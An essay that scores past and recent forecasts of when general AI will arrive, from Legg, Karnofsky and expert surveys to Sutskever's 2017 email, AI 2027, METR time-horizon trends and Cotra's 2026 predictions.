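Legg's reasoning about the route to general AI was partly right. He thought computing power would soon be sufficient and that the main problem was finding the right algorithms. He believed neuroscientists were close to understanding how the brain learns from reward, but that the cortex would remain mysterious for years. He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would work around this gap by building powerful models that could generate sequences of data, which would do the cortex's job. GPT-2, a language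 model of this kind, appeared in 2019. But Legg did not mention text, and none of the four techniques he listed became the basis of today's systems. He also underestimated how much more computing power developers would want.

By late 2025 Legg was giving a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defines this as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which could also match exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory, would follow three to six years later. In November 2026 he raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg. His date has held up very well, though it is easier to keep because "human-level" can mean either minimal or full AGI, which he places several years apart.

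In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would exist within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify by doing the work that earns more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers. It could also qualify by replacing human scientists in developing a revolutionary technology, even if it couldn't drive a truck.

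Karnofsky put little weight on surveys because he thought most respondents answered without much thought. He also pointed out that surveys would miss it if a few approaches turned out to work on nearly everything, because they would count the people working on those approaches the same as everyone else. He relied more on long discussions with researchers, among them Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. They listed the kinds of reasoning AI still could not do, then asked what each would require. None clearly needed decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

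That is close to what happened with language models, and it is the best reasoning about dates from the period. The forecast itself, a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI arrives by 2036, is very hard to get wrong because it is consistent with either outcome. Karnofsky needed only a minimum probability to decide whether the risks deserved money.

Sceptics in these years mostly avoided giving dates. Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, compared working to stop AI from turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but that he didn't know. Karnofsky looked for a systematic argument behind this view and could not find one.

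In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled 80 fellows of a leading AI society about superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to Walsh, none of them expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. They were right about the first 10 years. The most popular answer, "more than 25 years", has no upper limit and can't be confirmed before 2041.

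### OpenAI's predictions of July 2017

OpenAI's leaders were much bolder in private. In February 2016 Musk told Sutskever that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years. Sutskever went much further on 12 July 2017, in an email to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI later published. It predicted four things "within the next three years", which means by July 2020:

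| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | Still unsolved in December 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | 2026, about six years late |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | Not before September 2025, at least five years late |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years late |

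The chatbot prediction was the closest. GPT-3 came out just before the deadline and could hold a conversation for a while, so on a lenient reading the prediction might have come true on time.

AI's progress in programming contests was slower. In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as an average entrant. In July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak still beat OpenAI's program in a ten-hour contest in Tokyo. That September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, within the usual five hours. The best human team solved 11 and a Google model solved 10. But one such result doesn't show that AI can win consistently. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made from contest problems, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated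 it*.

Whether the theorem prediction held up depends on what counts as AI. In 1996 a conventional proof-searching program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Sutskever presumably meant a system that learns. Such systems were settling open conjectures by the spring of 2026, and one from OpenAI solved the far more famous Navier–Stokes problem that September.

Sutskever got the order wrong as well as the timing. He gave all four predictions the same deadline, but he expected robotics to be finished while chatbots still could not pass for people. Instead, chatbots passed for people first, and home robots still need remote operators. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the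 time when it had instructions to play a particular character.

The email predicted that "in as little as four years" (2021), a single overnight experiment would use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if researchers had the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments with competing agents, which put AGI between 2023 and 2025. AGI did not arrive in those years by OpenAI's own definition, which covers most paid work.

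Sutskever attached no probabilities, and "as little as" suggests that he was describing a fast case. The forecast also assumed that hardware would improve tenfold a year, which it did not. Even so, a shorter-term forecast in the same email suggests general overconfidence. He wrote, "We will completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August," which was seven weeks away. Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network misclassifies them. Nine years later, attackers can still fool networks this way.

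Sutskever's date for AGI may still turn out to be closer than the surveys' dates. If AGI arrives in 2030, his date will have been five to seven years too early, and the 2016 respondents' combined date about 30 years too late. But he was wrong about the method, the order and the hardware, so a closer date would be a poor reason to trust his reasoning.

### How the dates moved

For six years the survey dates barely changed:

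| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The 2019 figure is for a different standard, the ability to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also repeated the original question to people who had answered it in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the forecast date moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift could be chance with so few people, but it gives no sign that the early language models had made them expect general AI sooner.

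The forecasts changed most between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all jobs moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The later survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among respondents from the old and new venues, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. The form of the question still affected the answers in 2023. People who named years gave an even chance within 17 years, while the answers of people who named probabilities implied 34 years.

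The latest large panel gives later dates than the 2023 survey, although its definition of AGI leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system on sale to the public must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

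The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert's middle estimate for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, estimated 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. The panel's experts were also predicting when their colleagues would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be years after it did.

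Laboratory leaders expect general AI much sooner. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that in October 2026 Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. His definition of AGI is demanding, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity. Kanchwala also cites Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, who predicted in January 2025 that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years. That forecast comes due between January 2027 and January 2028.

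These leaders see unreleased models and know their laboratories' plans. They also raise money on the expectation of AGI, as Sutskever was doing in 2017. The outside panel has no such stake, but most of its members have less information. Differing definitions alone cannot explain the gap of more than 20 years between the two groups' forecasts, since Hassabis's standard is at least as hard to meet as the panel's.

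### What can be scored now

The median respondent in 2012–13 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, and the combined 2016 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2025. Both dates passed without a machine that could do most human jobs, let alone every task.

The fact that general AI did not arrive within ten years is very weak evidence about who was right. In 2016, the median forecast among people who named probabilities was a 1% chance of general AI within ten years, and so a 99% chance that it would not arrive. Someone who said 10% gave a 90% chance to that outcome, so the evidence favours the 1% forecast by 99 to 90, or a factor of 1.1. It counts more heavily against bold forecasts. Someone who took Sutskever's email to mean an 80% chance by 2025 gave a 20% chance to what happened, and does 4.5 times worse than someone who said 10%.

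Revisions to the forecasts are more informative. People with consistent beliefs should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds, because if they expected to favour an earlier date next year, they should favour it now. One large revision can be a sensible response to news, but the 2023 respondents were mostly reacting to ChatGPT, which was built on methods that had been public for years. GPT-3 had already shown in 2020 how general such a model could be, yet forecasts in the 2022 survey hardly changed. Researchers probably updated too little on GPT-3 and then caught up when ChatGPT was widely discussed. However, each survey reached mostly different people, so some of the change may come from who answered.

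If general AI was expected to take 45 years, reaching several supposedly distant milestones in the first ten is a reason to expect it sooner. The 2016 respondents thought AI had a 5% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within a decade, and it did. Researchers were still underestimating progress in mathematics in December 2024, when a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, according to Todd. AI solved one 21 months later. Robotics is evidence for later dates, since progress on laundry and Lego has been slower than expected.

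### Were the long dates mistakes?

The case that these forecasts were mistaken rests on the reasons people probably had for them. Someone who said in 2016 that general AI was 45 years away presumably thought that language, mathematics and programming would take a long time. They didn't, so the estimate should have been much earlier, regardless of when general AI arrives. The researchers' later answers support this, since their dates moved closer as soon as they noticed what language models could do.

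One defence of the 2016 forecast is that the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, including plumbing, surgery and looking after small children. A machine that proves theorems but can't clear a table is far from meeting that definition. If robots take another 30 years to master physical work, the combined date of 2061 will look very accurate. The 2026 panel had seen most of the recent progress and still gave a middle date of 2050 for non-physical work alone.

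A 50% date also leaves room for earlier arrival. The combined 2016 forecast gave roughly a 15% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2029. If it arrives by then, the respondents can fairly say that things with a 15% chance happen quite often, though this defence makes the forecast almost impossible to refute with a single event. The defence doesn't work for the respondents who were asked about jobs and gave probabilities, because their median was 0.01% within 20 years.

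The long dates now look wrong for desk work but could still prove right for everything else. Most respondents were not asked to separate the two, and a single date for "every task" could not show this difference, which turned out to matter most. The answers about AI researchers come closest to isolating desk work, because that job is done almost entirely at a computer. In 2016, respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI could fully take over the job within 20 years was 1%. That period ends in 2036, and the forecast now looks the most likely of the survey's long-range answers to be wrong.

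## How more recent forecasts have done

The researchers surveyed in 2016 had to wait ten years to check their forecasts. Since then, forecasters have mostly predicted figures that would be published anyway, with deadlines of a year or two, so many of their forecasts can already be checked.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has the longest record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Its authors have graded 69 of their predictions from 2018 to 2025. They count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57% if a partial hit is worth half. They grade themselves, but they publish a reason for every verdict. The predictions don't include probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score to compare with the 2016 survey's, and making only safe predictions would raise the percentage.

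In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a much more detailed forecast. In its scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and is superintelligent by the end of the year. To grade its predictions for 2025, the group compared how fast each predicted quantity had changed in reality and in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the forecast pace. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category first. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) dropped some older predictions and raised the figure to 70–90%.

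### Benchmark scores

One of AI 2027's clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected increase.

Other forecasters were also too optimistic about this test. Around the end of 2024, a website called AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress in 2025, and 421 replied. Most were fairly junior AI professionals, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

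| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to about 72% and 24% while the survey was still open, which helped people who answered late. Even so, the median forecasts were good. They were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one, with no consistent bias.

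Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year's test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accuracy on test scores is therefore weak evidence about which group is right about general AI.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made a similar prediction for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She forecast the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 169. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Epoch AI.

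### Abilities

Many forecasters now predict METR's time horizon because it is easier to interpret than a test score. METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, or 80% for a stricter version. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

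In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

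An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling every seven months, so the median expert's forecast matched the old trend. The recent doubling time was about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the Mythos result would grow to about 12 hours by the end of December. Much stronger models have come out since May, so the panel's forecast was almost certainly too low.

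Cotra made the same kind of mistake. In January, when the record 50% horizon was just under five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

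She had also listed ten tasks for 2026, half of which she thought about 80% likely and half about 20%. On 13 August she scored them early, in *Hurtling through 2026*, on Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Field | 80% chance | Verdict | 20% chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | Not done |
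| Organising | Plan a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | On track | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

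The paper milestone was ambiguous because AI had proved more than a dozen open results, but some people doubted it could explain them well enough for a journal. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October greatly weaken that objection. If the paper and the story game count as done and the party and the short video as failures, Cotra's Brier score is 0.22. If the party and the video both succeed by 31 December, it falls to 0.10. The expected score would be 0.16 if her probabilities were exactly right. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

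The individuals who made the boldest forecasts usually expected progress to be faster than it was. The blogger jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year, found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated progress. Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Amodei had said in the spring of 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, though he did not make clear how to measure this. The sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks. Like the older collections of forecasts, jessicata's probably includes too many bold ones.

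Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would gain one dangerous ability. The AI Digest respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. They were apparently right, but the high rating also covered models that could give useful help to people with only basic training.

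### Money and public attention

Adoption was harder to predict than test scores. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given only about $19 billion. AI 2027 forecast $18 billion for OpenAI alone, much closer to the actual figure of about $20 billion.

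The same respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. AI 2027's biggest error as of August 2026 was also in forecasting public attention, although its authors suspect they chose a poor measure. The scenario had also expected China to merge its AI projects and give them top priority for chips by mid-2026, and its authors conceded that this had apparently not happened.

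The State of AI Report shows a similar pattern. Counting partial hits as half, it scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but 38% on both investment and geopolitics, which had only four predictions each. Many of the predictions it missed came true later than expected. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer. Some other predictions identified the right trend but named the wrong company.

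In the mid-2010s, companies expected people to adopt assistants that weren't yet good enough. By 2025 the products worked, and forecasters underestimated how much people would pay for them.

### Order and method

Cotra gave the olympiad problem and the children's party the same 80% chance. Several AI systems got full marks at the olympiad in July, while nobody had documented an AI organising a party from start to finish. So the 2016 respondents' largest error, underestimating AI at mathematics compared with practical tasks, has recurred on a smaller scale. One enthusiast on jessicata's list erred in the other direction, giving a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. AI solved one about nine months after that deadline.

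Very few of the scored forecasts name a method, so it is hard to say whether people have become better at predicting the route. In one that does, a researcher bet in October 2024 that a year later developers would mostly have stopped using Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. jessicata marked this partly correct because a newer algorithm called Muon had become popular and two leading Chinese models used it.

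### Why trends are easier to extend

A trend in ability combines the results of many methods. Suppose ten research projects each have an independent 10% chance of producing the next big improvement. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, but someone who picks one project in advance has only a 10% chance of being right. The incentives Muehlhauser described also make improvement more likely, because companies move money and staff to whichever project works.

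Measurement errors do less damage to a trend as well. If a horizon doubles every d months, its length after t months is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

If METR has misjudged how long people take by the same factor on every task, the horizon h₀ is wrong but the doubling time d is still right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast date by about five months if the doubling time is four months.

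Forecasts based on trends can still be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A forecaster who saw only the easier jump would have expected too much progress afterwards.

Horizon estimates also come mostly from tidy tasks with clear answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own work. These figures imply horizons at 80% success of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while Naam's extension of the METR trend to September gave 26.7 hours. One objection is that some real requests are impossible. If 15% were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.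 That would explain some of the hundredfold gap, but probably not all of it.

### Predictions about the route from here

Researchers now make at least four claims about what will lead to more general AI. The results in the last column would count against each one:

| Claim | Who holds it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will also improve other work | Leading laboratories, judging by how they train models | Horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling while models barely improve at tasks that need judgment |
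| AI needs world models learned from video and sensors | LeCun | Robots built on language models do ordinary housework reliably, and systems trained to predict video don't overtake them |
| AI has to keep learning after its release | Sutton and Javed, and partly Karpathy | A model with fixed weights and saved notes improves over months in a job as much as a new employee |
| AI doing AI research will make progress faster and faster | Lifland, Kokotajlo and Cotra | AI does most of the research, but progress does not speed up further |

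The claim about reinforcement learning has had one partial test. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen good arguments that a big increase in this training might raise the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. The horizon's doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135, but the horizon did not jump to eight hours.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can increase that amount 50-fold while raising its total by only half. Once the share is 50%, the company can at most double it by reallocating computing power. This prediction is still being tested. Time horizons were still growing exponentially in November 2026, but Newsroom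 America reported that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One forecaster gave about a 75% chance that by February 2026 a small model using continual learning, which means constantly updating its weights, would match GPT-4, but this did not happen. Models with fixed weights can still do a lot. Claude models, for example, finished two Pokémon games in May and June. Slay the Spire 2 is a better test of learning because the game is new, so models are less likely to have memorised guides to it. AI still plays it much worse than top players do.

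The fourth claim has recently changed forecasts the most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February Lifland's group had judged this part of the scenario to be behind schedule, and in August its most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The group now expects AI to be able to replace a laboratory's human researchers in 2027.

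Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress takes more than doubling researchers' output. Part of the progress comes from bigger training runs, so better algorithms have to arrive perhaps three times as fast. Finding them takes labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × C), so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which is close to that ninefold increase.

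Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the finding is strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Results on ordinary work are also less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.
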